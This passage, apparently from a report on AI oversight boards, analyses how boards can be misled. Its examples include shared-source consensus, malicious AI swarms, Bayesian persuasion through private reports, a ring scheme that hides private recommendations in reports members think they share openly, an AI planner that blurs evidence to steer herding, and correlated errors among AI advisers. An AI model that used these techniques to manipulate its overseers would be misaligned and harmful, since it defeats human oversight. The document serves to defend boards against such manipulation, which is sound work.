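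The fourth row comes from an experiment in which participants first said which kind of agreement was more believable. Half chose agreement based on separate sources, a third saw no difference and the rest preferred a shared source. Even those who chose separate sources did not give them significantly more weight when they read the articles. But this comparison involved only about 80 people, and the six-point gap was larger than in the earlier experiments, so they may have partly applied their own principle.

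Giving weight to a shared source can be reasonable. Yousif and colleagues point out that if several journalists choose to cite the same expert, a reader may reasonably conclude that the expert is well qualified. Students who cannot check an economic claim might still have picked the source they found most persuasive. How an overseer's colleagues came to rely on the same report therefore matters. If four of them searched separately and all chose one consultant's report, their choice is some evidence that the consultant is good, but their shared reliance on the report is no such evidence if the developer sent it to all four.

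Participants were much better at discounting a shared source in the bear experiment. If only one student claims to have seen a bear, four articles quoting him are clearly based on one sighting. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest when people can't observe the answer directly and must rely on someone's interpretation of data. Most safety questions before an oversight board require this kind of interpretation. An overseer may recognise that four accounts of an accident come from one witness, but miss that four assessments of a system's risk rest on one set of tests.

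Later studies have looked for conditions in which people do better. Scimex's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* describes experiments by Connor Desai and colleagues at the University of New South Wales. The researchers began by repeating the Yale study, and wanted to know whether people treat the two kinds of agreement alike because they assume that even separate experts share data or methods. Participants recognised real agreement better when the researchers explained where the information came from and how the original sources reached their conclusions. *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear* similarly found that people consider independence if they can see why it matters.

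In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 US adults judged 60 real claims after reading mock social media posts. Almost all moved towards whatever the posts agreed on, but only about a quarter consistently gave more weight to posts with separate sources. *Here's Your Evidence* (2024) notes that AI fact-checking agents correct people more effectively when they cite several primary sources, and suggests that the illusion of many sources may be stronger when people hear from other people, or on certain topics.

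These results suggest that listing each document's sources may not be enough for a board. Members also need to know how the authors reached their conclusions and which authors used the same data. Even then, some members will probably count the documents instead of the sources.

### Manufactured consensus in practice

One source can look like many without any central plan. Yousif and colleagues describe a 2018 study of blogs that deny climate change, which found that more than 80 per cent relied on one person, who claimed to be an expert on polar bears but had never done any relevant research. A reader of several of these blogs would have seen them agree, and would have had to follow their references to discover why.

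In other cases, someone creates the appearance of agreement on purpose. Social media companies call it coordinated inauthentic behaviour when one organiser runs many accounts that pretend to be unconnected people. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-backed organisation, ran a well-known campaign of this kind on Twitter around the 2016 US election. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the campaign's content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The paper adds that the campaign also aimed to spread uncertainty and distrust, so these measures may not capture everything it achieved.

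In a 2026 article in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could remove some of the limits on human-run campaigns, which are expensive and slow to adapt. They describe "malicious AI swarms", groups of AI-controlled personas that keep their identities and memories over time, vary what they write while working towards a shared goal, and need little human supervision to respond to the people they meet. These swarms could produce "synthetic consensus", in which readers see many apparently independent people agreeing and adjust their own views to match.

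Some of the elements already exist. According to Schroeder and colleagues, language models have shifted people's deep-seated beliefs in laboratory studies, and deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns of Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which publishes the same articles on hundreds of websites that few people visit, and infer that these are meant mainly for the software that collects training data for AI models. If they are right, false agreement could also reach overseers through an AI system they consult.

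The effects of complete swarms on public opinion are still a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues separate documented trends from projections, and say the harms depend on how platforms, governments and users respond. They expect some people to become more sceptical of what they read online, or to move to smaller communities and verified news outlets, which would weaken a swarm's influence. But they also expect swarms to be harder to detect than older networks of false accounts, because detection usually relies on finding accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent, and AI personas can vary their behaviour much more. This variety hides the personas' common origin, whereas the persuader in the theorem used disagreement to make better use of wrong reports. Someone who takes variety as proof of independence could be misled by either method.

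A campaign may also need people. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines the risks for Africa, treats swarms that join and influence political communities online as plausible. It treats campaigns that combine people and AI as more likely than fully autonomous ones, because effective operations still depend on networks with local roots.

None of this evidence comes from oversight boards. Members know who sits on their board, so an invented persona is more likely to reach them from outside, for instance through a public consultation or letters that claim to come from users. The 2016 campaign's weak results are not very reassuring, because a persuader needs to reach only a handful of readers to influence a board. But overseers have less reason than voters to follow public opinion on a technical question, such as how often a safeguard fails, because most of the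 public has no evidence about it. They are more likely to give weight to agreement among named experts, so a developer would probably gain more from briefing five real experts with the same report than from inventing thousands of supporters.

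## Would a board of fully rational members be safe, and does it help if they compare notes?

A board whose members reason perfectly avoids the mistakes described so far, such as counting one report several times. A persuader can still steer it by choosing which member to inform first or by designing the evidence members see.

Economists call the design of evidence Bayesian persuasion. As in the model of correlation neglect, the persuader commits in advance to how the evidence will depend on the truth, but members now know the design and update their beliefs correctly. The persuader can't raise or lower such members' beliefs on average, but a vote depends only on whether a belief is high enough. The persuader therefore designs evidence that, as often as possible, raises members' beliefs just enough for them to approve.

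### One public report or five private ones

Suppose a developer needs three votes from a board of five. Each member starts out 30 per cent sure that the proposal is good and votes for it if she becomes at least 50 per cent sure, so without any evidence the board refuses.

With one public report, the developer can win 60 per cent of the time, the same as with a single overseer who starts with the same belief and sees one test result. Out of 100 proposals, the board approves all 30 good ones and 30 of the 70 bad ones, because a favourable report leaves members exactly 50 per cent sure that a proposal is good.

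The developer does better by giving each member a private report. When the proposal is good, all five reports are favourable. When it is bad, the developer gives favourable reports to exactly three members, picked at random, five-sevenths of the time. Otherwise all five are unfavourable. Out of 100 proposals, each member sees a favourable report on the 30 good ones and on 30 bad ones, which is three-fifths of the 50 bad proposals where three members get one. When she sees a favourable report, she is again 50 per cent sure the proposal is good, and she approves. The board approves all 50 of those bad proposals as well as the 30 good ones, so the developer wins 80 per cent of the time.

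The difference comes from how many members the developer misleads each time. A rational member will trust favourable reports only if they are right at least as often as they are wrong, so over 100 proposals the developer can mislead each member at most 30 times, or 150 times across the board. A public report misleads all five members at once, so the developer can get 30 bad proposals approved. Private reports mislead only the three members whose votes the developer needs, so it can get 50 approved.

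Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi (2025), in *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication*, give the general formulas. If a persuader needs k votes out of n, where k is a majority, and everyone starts with belief p, the highest chances of approval are

public report: 2p

private reports: p × (n + k)/k.

These hold as long as p is below k/(n + k), which is 37.5 per cent on this board. If members start out more confident than that, private reports can win every time.

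With no reports, this board would refuse everything and be right 70 per cent of the time. With the public report, it is still right 70 per cent of the time, because the 30 good proposals it now approves are offset by 30 bad ones. Under the private scheme, it is right only 50 per cent of the time. Yet each member's own vote is still right 70 per cent of the time, so no member could detect the board's decline by checking her own record.

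Rationality does limit how many systems the developer can get approved. An overseer who mistook ten copies of one result for separate tests approved 94 per cent of systems. With rational members who start from the same belief and read their reports separately, the developer can get at most 80 per cent approved.

They would do better still if they thought about when their votes matter. Under the private scheme, all five members approve a good proposal, so one vote changes nothing. A single vote is decisive only when exactly three members approve, and then the proposal is always bad. A member who realised this would vote against it despite her favourable report. Kerman and colleagues assume instead that members vote for whichever option they think is more likely to be right.

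### Comparing some reports can be worse than comparing none

The private scheme fails if all five members share their reports with one another, because a mixture of favourable and unfavourable reports appears only when the proposal is bad. The developer can then do no better than with a public report, and wins 60 per cent of the time.

Kerman and colleagues show that an additional comparison does not always bring the figure closer to 60. In their model, members see their own reports and those of their direct contacts, and the persuader knows who those contacts are. For the board of five, their method gives the following results.

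| Who compares reports | Highest chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% |
| Two separate pairs, with the fifth member alone | 75% |
| Everyone in a ring, each with two neighbours | 80% |
| The chair with each of the others, who don't compare among themselves | 70% |
| Four members with one another, with the fifth alone | 60% |
| Everyone with everyone | 60% |

Pairing members lowers the developer's chances. Two members who compare reports see the same evidence and vote the same way, so the developer can no longer mislead one without the other. But if the members then add three more links to turn the pairs into a ring, the developer's chances rise back to what they were before anyone compared reports.

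A ring helps the developer because no two members see the same set of reports. Suppose the developer wants to give one member a private recommendation. It puts a 0 or a 1 in her report and in each of her two neighbours' reports. An even total means "approve" and an odd total means "refuse". She sees all three digits, while each neighbour sees two and the other two members see one each. Any two of the digits are random, so only she learns the recommendation. The developer can do the same for every member, sending five private recommendations through reports that members think they are sharing openly. A real developer probably wouldn't use digits, but it might split an explanation across several documents that mean little separately.

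Kerman and colleagues state the general condition in terms of information domination, where one member dominates another if she sees every report that he sees. Members of an isolated pair dominate each other, and a chair who compares reports with everyone dominates the whole board. On a ring of more than three people, no member dominates another. Babichenko and colleagues showed earlier that if no member of a network dominates another, the persuader can do as well as if members never spoke. New links can help the persuader only if they stop at least one member from dominating another.

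The persuader's chances can easily rise when separate groups start talking. Suppose nine people work in three teams of three and compare reports only within their teams. The persuader needs five votes, and everyone starts with a belief of one-third. The highest chance of approval is 83 per cent. If each person also compares reports with a counterpart in each of the other teams, it rises to 93 per cent, the same as if nobody compared anything. Kerman and colleagues prove similar results for groups organised around a central person who hears everyone. If such a group has more members than the number of votes the persuader needs, and there are enough people outside it, some set of links to the outsiders raises the persuader's chances to the maximum.

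In other arrangements, adding links doesn't help the developer. If the chair already compares reports with everyone, further links among the others can't raise the developer's chances above 70 per cent, because the chair still sees everything they see. If two members compare reports with everyone, including each other, the developer's chances are already down to 60 per cent. They are also 60 per cent when four members share everything and the fifth is alone, and connecting the fifth to the others doesn't change that.

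If the members of the five-person ring pass on the reports they have been shown, everyone soon sees all five and the developer is back at 60 per cent. The danger is therefore greatest on a board where members compare notes with a few regular contacts but don't pass on the reports they see. The persuader also has to know exactly who those contacts are, which is easier for a developer that has worked with a board for years than for an outsider.

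### When the persuader can't control who hears what

A persuader who releases information into a large network has much less control. *Persuasion in Networks* (Zhang, 2024) compares two ways of reaching a very large population that contains believers, who would already do what the persuader wants, and sceptics, who would not. The persuader can send everyone the same public signal, or give a signal to a few people who pass it on if it persuades them.

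Zhang finds that a persuader who cares about the average number of people persuaded does at least as well with public signals as with targeted ones, unless sceptics are sufficiently better connected than believers. The persuader would like to show the evidence only to sceptics, since it might change believers' minds. But a signal affects many people only if it spreads widely, and after that the choice of first recipients no longer determines who sees it. The result holds even if people mostly talk to others who share their starting views.

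A persuader who dislikes risk may prefer the network to a public announcement. People who hear nothing through the network can't tell whether there was no good news or it failed to reach them, so silence puts believers off less than it would if news were announced publicly. In a vote, if believers are only slightly short of the number needed, the persuader wants reliable, moderate support from sceptics, which the network may provide. If believers are few and the threshold is high, the persuader needs nearly everyone at once and does better with a public signal. For an overseer, these results are most relevant to large public consultations, because a board is small enough for a persuader to reach each member directly.

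Gossip also works against the persuader when each message is true and timestamped. Tekez, Bastopcu and Gezici (2026), in *Strategic Information Transmission over Gossip Networks*, modelled a situation that switches between two states. A sender wants receivers to believe that the situation is in the state it prefers. It can't lie, but it can report that state more often than the other. The receivers gossip by passing their latest update to one another and keeping whichever is newer.

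Suppose a system alternates between safe and unsafe, and stays in each condition for a year on average. Its developer updates each of five overseers about four times a year while the system is safe and about once a year while it is unsafe. If the overseers never talk, each believes the system is safe 67 per cent of the time, although it is safe only half the time, and each is right 72 per cent of the time. If they share every update immediately, they believe it is safe 56 per cent of the time and are right 90 per cent of the time. When the system becomes unsafe, most overseers still believe it is safe because of an old update, and sharing lets them all correct this as soon as one of them receives a new one.

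Tekez and colleagues prove that more gossip always helps the receivers and hurts the sender whenever the sender reports its preferred state more often than the other state. Gossip itself favours neither state, and would help a sender who reported the other state more often. Their receivers are not fully rational, since they believe the newest update. A Bayesian overseer would also learn from silence, because a developer that reports good news quickly and has sent nothing for months probably has no good news to report.

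The two models differ mainly in what people share. In one, they share dated facts, which mean the same thing to everyone, and a newer fact replaces an older one. In Kerman and colleagues' model, they share reports that the persuader designs as a set, and the persuader can make a report's meaning depend on which other reports a member sees.

### When members exaggerate to one another

The members considered so far pass on evidence faithfully, but members who want to persuade their colleagues have a reason not to. *Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics* (Munif, Couthures and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem without an outside persuader. In its model, members hold private views between −1 (firmly against) and 1 (firmly in favour), and each makes a public statement on the same scale. Listeners then average their own views with the statements they hear.

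Each speaker wants the listeners to end up at his own view. He knows that they will also give weight to their own views and to other speakers, which he expects to be neutral on average. An honest statement would therefore move them only part of the way, so he multiplies his view by an exaggeration factor:

factor = (sum of the listeners' weights on him) / (sum of the squares of those weights).

Suppose each of five members keeps half the weight on her own view and divides the rest equally among the other four. Each listener then gives a speaker a weight of 1/8, so the speaker exaggerates by a factor of (4/8)/(4/64) = 8. A member who is slightly in favour, at 0.1, will say 0.8. Anyone at 0.125 or above will say 1, the strongest statement available. On a board of nine with the same habits, the factor is 16, because members exaggerate more when their colleagues give their statements less weight.

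Naive listeners take these statements at face value. They treat a colleague at 0.2 and one at 0.9 as both completely convinced, so the board's opinions move towards the extremes.

Bayesian listeners know that speakers exaggerate and allow for it. They can't just divide every statement by eight, because speakers would then exaggerate even more. Munif and colleagues prove that members can't credibly reveal their exact views to such listeners. Statements fall into a limited number of broad stances, and listeners interpret each stance as the average view of the people who take it. If private views are spread evenly over the scale, everyone on the five-member board whose view is more than about 0.033 from neutral takes one of the two outermost stances, however many stances are available. Listeners interpret the favourable one as a view of about 0.5, which is correct on average, but they can't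 tell mild support from strong support.

Listening rationally therefore protects members from being misled by their colleagues, but it can't recover what those colleagues decline to say. A round of opinions on such a board conveys little more than a show of hands would. Members can avoid this problem by showing one another the original reports, as long as they can't alter them. The model probably overstates the problem for a real board, because speakers in the model face no penalty for exaggerating, while colleagues who meet for years can remember who always claims to be certain.

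### Steering the herd

If members vote in turn, each can also infer something about earlier voters' evidence from their votes. After enough votes in one direction, a rational member will follow the majority whatever her own evidence suggests. Economists call this herding, or an information cascade. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He et al., 2025) examines what happens if a planner, such as an AI system that supplies information, controls how precise each person's evidence is.

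In the model, each person receives a private report that is either favourable or unfavourable. The report's precision is the probability that it is right, which ranges from 50 per cent (worthless) to 100 per cent. The planner chooses the precision separately for each person, and any change from a normal level reduces its payoff. Everyone knows the chosen precision and sees all earlier decisions. The planner doesn't know the truth, and it can't lie or leave out reports it dislikes. A biased planner wants everyone to approve regardless of the truth.

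Suppose the normal precision is 70 per cent, and earlier votes have made the board 60 per cent sure that a system is safe. An unfavourable report would lower the next member's belief to 39 per cent, so she would refuse. She has a 54 per cent chance of receiving a favourable report and approving. If the planner lowers the precision to 59 per cent, an unfavourable report leaves her 51 per cent sure, so she approves with either report. Later members therefore learn nothing from her vote and remain 60 per cent sure, and the planner can do the same with each of them.

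The table shows how the planner can change the next vote at different levels of belief.

| Belief that the system is safe | Chance of approval at 70% precision | Planner's change | Chance of approval afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | Raise precision to 75% | 37.5% |
| 40% | 46% | Lower precision to 60% | 48% |
| 60% | 54% | Lower precision to 59% | 100% |
| 80% | 100% | None | 100% |

Arghal and colleagues prove that the biased planner's best policy broadly depends on how far members already lean towards approval, although the exact boundaries vary with costs and with how much the planner values later votes. When members are close to settling on refusal, the planner pays for better evidence in the hope of a surprise. When they are slightly doubtful, it may supply the least precise report that can still change their minds. When they are near even odds, it keeps the reports informative,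 hoping to build support. Once they are more firmly in favour, it blurs the reports just enough that nobody acts on them. It does nothing when members favour approval strongly enough to ignore a normal report, or are so opposed that changing their minds would cost too much.

Blurring the evidence harms members even though every report is honest. The member in the example now decides correctly 60 per cent of the time, down from the 70 per cent she would have managed at 70 per cent precision. A planner that wanted members to decide correctly would never gain by lowering precision, so an unexplained drop in the quality of evidence just as a board turns favourable is a reason for suspicion.

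Comparing notes helps here because the members' reports contain information that their votes don't reveal. If five members with independent reports of 59 per cent precision showed them to one another before voting, they would approve unless at least four reports were unfavourable, and they would be right about 67 per cent of the time instead of 60. In this model the errors in different members' reports are independent, which prevents the planner from using the kind of joint design that makes a ring dangerous.

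Arghal and colleagues also ran simulations in which language models played every part. Some decided in turn whether to buy a new car, one acted as the planner, and another wrote messages of the chosen precision tailored to each buyer. Unlike perfectly rational buyers, these buyers reacted too little to messages that supported their beliefs and too much to messages that contradicted them, so they needed stronger agreement among earlier buyers before following the herd.

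The planner model's choices were nevertheless close to the mathematically best ones, differing by less than 10 per cent at most levels of belief. When biased, it also invested in precise messages to escape an unfavourable belief and lowered precision near the midpoint. It phased out its investment more gradually than the theory recommends, which suited buyers whom one contrary message could still sway. The mathematically best policy was designed for rational buyers and worked less well on these buyers.

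When the car was bad, both the biased mathematical planner and the biased language model reduced buyers' welfare by 40 to 50 per cent compared with having no planner, on a measure that counts only losses from wrong decisions. The simulations included no people, and Arghal and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about how well language models stand in for them. Members of a real board would rarely know how precise their information is, so a planner could make it less precise without their noticing.

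## What changes when every member consults the same AI system?

Overseers may all use the same AI system to summarise documents, answer technical questions or prepare for a meeting. This shared adviser then becomes a common source for their opinions. If it mainly passes members' own opinions back to them, it changes how much influence each member has. It may also add evidence of its own, in which case everyone who relies on it picks up the same errors.

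### An adviser that learns from the people it advises

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, added an AI system to the DeGroot model. In each round, the system takes a weighted average of the members' current opinions:

m(t) = α₁p₁(t) + α₂p₂(t) + … + αₙpₙ(t).

The training weights α sum to one, and each shows how heavily a member's opinions count in the data the system learns from. The system then mixes this average with its own previous output:

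a(t+1) = ρa(t) + (1 − ρ)m(t).

A low ρ means that the system updates quickly, because little of its old output survives each round. Members listen to one another as before, but member i now gives the system a share βᵢ of his attention:

pᵢ(t+1) = (1 − βᵢ)[Tᵢ₁p₁(t) + … + Tᵢₙpₙ(t)] + βᵢa(t).

Unlike a fixed source, the AI system keeps learning from the members. They therefore reach a consensus that is still a weighted average of their own first estimates, and the system changes only the weights.

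Acemoglu and colleagues measure the result by the learning gap, the distance between the final consensus and the plain average of the first estimates. They assume that everyone is equally well informed, so the plain average is also the Bayesian benchmark. On the original five-member board, the consensus without AI is 17.5 per cent and the plain average is 22 per cent, a gap of 4.5 percentage points.

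This theoretical working paper has not been peer reviewed. It describes large populations whose opinions feed into the training of AI models, so applying it to a board is an inference. The closest equivalent for a board is probably an assistant that reads members' comments, keeps a running summary of what the board thinks and shows it to everyone.

### The five-member board with an AI adviser

Suppose each member of the original board gives the system 0.2 of their attention, and ρ is 0.5. Under the paper's starting conditions, members talk for one round without the system, while the system computes its first output as the weighted average of their first estimates. After that, the members and the system follow the equations above.

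The influence equation now covers six participants, the five members and the system. Let s be the weight that the system's first output carries in the final consensus. The system gives its own output a weight of 0.5 and every member gives it 0.2, so

s = 0.5s + 0.2(1 − s),

which makes s equal to 2/7. The members' opinions after the first round carry the other 5/7.

If the system weighs all members equally, the chair's first estimate makes up 1/5 of its first output. Her estimate also makes up half of every member's opinion after the first round, including her own. Her influence weight is therefore

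2/7 × 1/5 + 5/7 × 1/2 = 29/70, or 41 per cent.

The other four members are in identical positions, so they split the remaining 59 per cent and get 14.6 per cent each.

Now suppose the system carries only one ordinary member's view. His first estimate reaches the consensus by three routes: through the system's first output, which simply repeats it, through his own opinion after the first round, half of which is his first estimate, and through the chair's opinion after that round, which takes 1/8 from him. To add these up, we need the weights of the two opinions, c for the chair's and x for his. Members leave 0.8 of their attention for one another, so

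c = 0.8 × 1/2 × 5/7 = 2/7

x = 0.8 × (c/8 + x/2) + 0.5 × 2/7, which gives x = 2/7.

The last term for x is the attention the system pays him. His influence weight is then

2/7 + 1/2 × 2/7 + 1/8 × 2/7 = 13/28, or 46 per cent.

The table gives the influence weights in per cent and the error variance of the consensus when each member's own error has variance v.

| Whose opinions the system carries | Chair | Favoured ordinary member | Each other member | Error variance |
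|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 50 | – | 12.5 | 0.31v |
| Everyone's, equally | 41.4 | – | 14.6 | 0.26v |
| One ordinary member's | 35.7 | 46.4 | 6.0 | 0.35v |
| The chair's | 64.3 | – | 8.9 | 0.45v |

The weights in every row sum to 100, allowing for rounding. Running the equations for equal training weights gives the same answer. The system's output falls from 22 to 19.75 and then 19.1 per cent, the chair's estimate rises from 17.5 to 18.4 and then 18.7, and everyone settles at 18.8. The learning gap falls from 4.5 points to 3.2.

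A shared adviser can therefore correct or distort a group's estimates without stating anything false. In the third row, the system accurately reports what one member thinks, and this nearly quadruples his influence. A persuader who could choose whose comments the system reads could steer the group without changing anyone's first estimate.

A single decision may not reveal the distortion. If the favoured member started at 30 per cent, the board settles at 21.7, closer to the benchmark than it would have been with equal training weights, but only because his high estimate happens to offset the chair's low one. Over many decisions, this board would have a higher error variance than one without the system.

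A system that updates slowly preserves more of what it learned before the discussion began, whether it learned from every member or only one. At ρ = 0.9, its first output has a weight of 2/3 instead of 2/7. Equal training weights then reduce the chair's influence to 30 per cent, but a system that carries one ordinary member's view raises that member's influence to 75 per cent. At ρ = 0.1, the corresponding figures are 45 and 39 per cent.

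### Why speed matters when nobody knows the network

Acemoglu and colleagues asked whether one set of training weights could help a population even if the system's designers don't know who listens to whom. They divided people into a majority and a minority, with members of each group talking mostly among themselves. They measured segregation by h, the number of times more likely a person is to be connected to someone in their own group than to someone in the other group.

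Segregation gives the majority more influence than its size warrants. When h is 4, a majority twice the size of the minority has 75 per cent of the influence but only two-thirds of the evidence. Training weights could correct this, but the right correction depends on h and on how much each group uses the system. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore looked for weights that would shrink the learning gap at every level of segregation within a wide range and for every pattern of use.

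They prove that there is a threshold for ρ above which some range of training weights passes this test. Below the threshold, the system updates quickly and no range passes. A fast system learns from opinions that segregation has already distorted and feeds the distortion back to the people it came from, whereas a slow system relies more on what people thought before they influenced one another.

The proof shows that the threshold is at least 1/2, and it can be much higher. If the majority is twice as large as the minority and h can be anywhere from 5 to 41, the paper's formulas give a threshold of about 0.98, so the system could take only about 2 per cent of each new output from current opinions. But this test is extremely demanding, because the same weights have to work both in a moderately divided population and in one where the groups hardly speak.

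A board is in a better position, because its chair can find out who talks to whom. When the network and the use of the system are known, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that some range of training weights improves on discussion alone at any updating speed. However, if both groups use the system equally and the majority is twice as large, giving the majority more than 80 per cent of the training weight always makes learning worse, because that is more influence than it would have even under extreme segregation. When people rely on the system only a little, giving the minority more than half the weight helps at intermediate levels of segregation, but it overcorrects when the groups mix freely and also does harm when they are almost separate.

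### One system or several

Members of a board often know about different subjects. Acemoglu and colleagues compare one global system, which uses the same training weights on every subject, with several local systems, each of which learns only from the people who know its subject. Those people also rely more on their subject's local system than people who know other subjects do.

Suppose a board has three technical members and two legal ones, and members are twice as likely to listen to someone from their own group as to someone from the other. The board's answer to a technical or legal question should depend only on evidence from the matching group. Without AI, the technical group has 63 per cent of the influence on both kinds of question, so people with no evidence have 37 per cent of the influence on technical questions and 63 per cent on legal ones.

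If each subject has its own system and ρ is 0.5, members give 0.3 of their attention to the system for their own subject and 0.1 to the other. The misplaced influence falls to 22 per cent on technical questions and 41 per cent on legal ones. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, in their model, local systems reduce misplaced influence on both subjects.

A global system must do worse than the two local systems on at least one subject. If it leaves the technical group with a share x of the influence on every subject, the misplaced share is 1 − x on technical questions and x on legal ones. These shares always add up to 100 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for the two local systems.

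The comparison depends on the model's assumption that people who know nothing about a subject start with an estimate of zero, which others average in as if it were evidence. A legal member who declined to guess a failure rate would not introduce this error. The benefit of local systems also comes from matching the training weights to the subject, so a single AI product could provide the same benefit by learning about legal questions only from the legal members.

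### An adviser with evidence of its own

So far the system has begun by reading the members' first estimates. If it began with its own opinion instead, that opinion would carry the same weight of 2/7, more than any ordinary member has on the original board. If the system weighed members equally but started at zero, the board would settle at 12.5 per cent, below its approval threshold of 15 per cent.

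An adviser with good evidence should help a board, but it also gives the members' opinions a shared error. Suppose n estimates each have an error variance of v, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Then

variance of the average = v × [1 + (n − 1)r]/n.

If r is zero, this is v/n, as for independent estimates. If r is one, it is v, and the other members add nothing. Dividing v by this variance gives the number of independent estimates that the n estimates are worth:

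n/[1 + (n − 1)r].

With five members and a correlation of r = 0.8, the variance of the average estimate is 0.84v, where v is the variance of a single estimate. The five estimates together give about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Adding members hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent estimates cannot exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here. An overseer who sees five colleagues agree therefore learns little more than she would from asking one of them.

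These correlations can arise even when every member uses the adviser sensibly. Suppose each of five members has independent evidence with error variance v, and the adviser's error is independent of theirs. Each member combines his own estimate with the adviser's, weighting them by precision, and the board then takes an unweighted average of the results. The table shows the error variance as a multiple of v.

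| Adviser's precision | One member | Board's average | Best possible pooling | Independent opinions the five are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 5 |
| Same as a member's | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| 3 times a member's | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| 10 times a member's | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 1.1 |

When all five members of a board consult the same adviser, and it is as precise as each of them, the error variance of each member's estimate falls by half, but that of the board's average rises by half. Each member is right to give the adviser half the weight in his own estimate. The adviser then also has half the weight in the board's average, although it provided only one of the six pieces of evidence. If each member of a board of n gives the adviser the weight that is best for his own estimate, the board's average improves only if the adviser is more than n −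 2 times as precise as a member, which is more than three times on a board of five and more than seven times on a board of nine.

Members are unlikely to notice the problem, because each has become more accurate. A very good adviser is still worth having, as the last row shows, but the board then depends almost entirely on one source. A persuader who can change that source's answers will sway every member at once, as a shared briefing would.

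Experiments with live groups have begun to test whether people actually absorb an AI system's errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for signs of this on Metaculus, a forecasting website. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, he compared the users' combined forecast shortly before the launch with the one a few months later. The forecasts had moved towards what language models would predict, but no significant effect remained after he allowed for their movement towards the truth. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and Metaculus users are unusually skilled forecasters, so it provides little evidence of how boards would behave.

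### Do different models make different mistakes?

A board could try to avoid a shared error by having its members consult models from different companies. This works only if the models' mistakes differ too.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used two public sets of multiple-choice results, one covering 71 models and the other 349. In the first, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Using more accurate models may therefore reduce the number of errors but increase the share that the models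 have in common.

Shared mistakes also matter when one AI system assesses another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistakes. An overseer who asks an AI adviser to check a developer's system could miss errors for the same reason.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula for correlated estimates to a panel of nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, in 1,000 cases that 100 people had also judged. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of them. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes.

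The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 per cent of the time. On two similar sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but nobody could have known which model to pick without seeing the answers. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

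Choosing models from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent votes on the cases where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, and 2.0 on a different task with fixed answers.

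Spiro found an even higher correlation in forecasting. Across 568 questions about whether an event would happen, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. All three tended to overestimate the chance that the event would happen. But his way of measuring errors exaggerates their similarity. He subtracted the outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast probability, so two forecasters who both say 50 per cent to every question will have identical errors, even if neither is biased.

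Similar results appear in law, where boards often need advice. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the majority vote often did not select that answer.

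*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) found that agreement between models can be valuable when wrong answers differ from one another. The paper compared two ways of choosing among twelve solutions from one model on 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Choosing that model's most common answer was right 37 per cent of the time. Choosing the answer that a panel of models from different developers agreed on was right 57 per cent of the time, the highest rate possible for any method of choosing among those solutions.

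Liu's model of shared error explains why results vary by subject. The chance that a whole panel agrees on a wrong answer is the chance that all its members are wrong, multiplied by the chance that they all make the same mistake. Suppose all four models on a panel are wrong on the same fifth of questions. If each wrong model has a 20 per cent chance of giving the most tempting wrong answer, all four will agree on it for about 0.03 per cent of all questions. If that chance is 90 per cent, the figure rises to 13 per cent. In Liu's tests, the whole panel never agreed on a wrong answer to the competition problems, but did so on 3 per cent of graduate science questions and 14 per cent of a broad set of multiple-choice questions. Some of this difference arises because wrong models are more likely to coincide when there are fewer answers to choose from.

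An oversight board's questions are often closer to the second kind. A mathematical error can produce almost any answer, but the question of whether a system is safe enough to release has only two, and a plausible report may push every model towards the same one.

Kohli's correlation gives a rough idea of what a board could gain from variety. In the earlier example, five members each give equal weight to their own evidence and to an equally precise adviser. If they all use the same system, the error variance of their average is 0.30v, compared with 0.20v without AI. If each uses a different model and the models' errors have a correlation of 0.39, the variance falls to 0.18v, slightly better than without AI. At a correlation of 0.77 it is 0.25v, which is worse than without AI. The break-even point is a correlation of 0.5. These correlations come from yes-or-no errors and forecasts, whereas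 the board is estimating a failure rate, and nobody has measured the correlation on a real board's questions.

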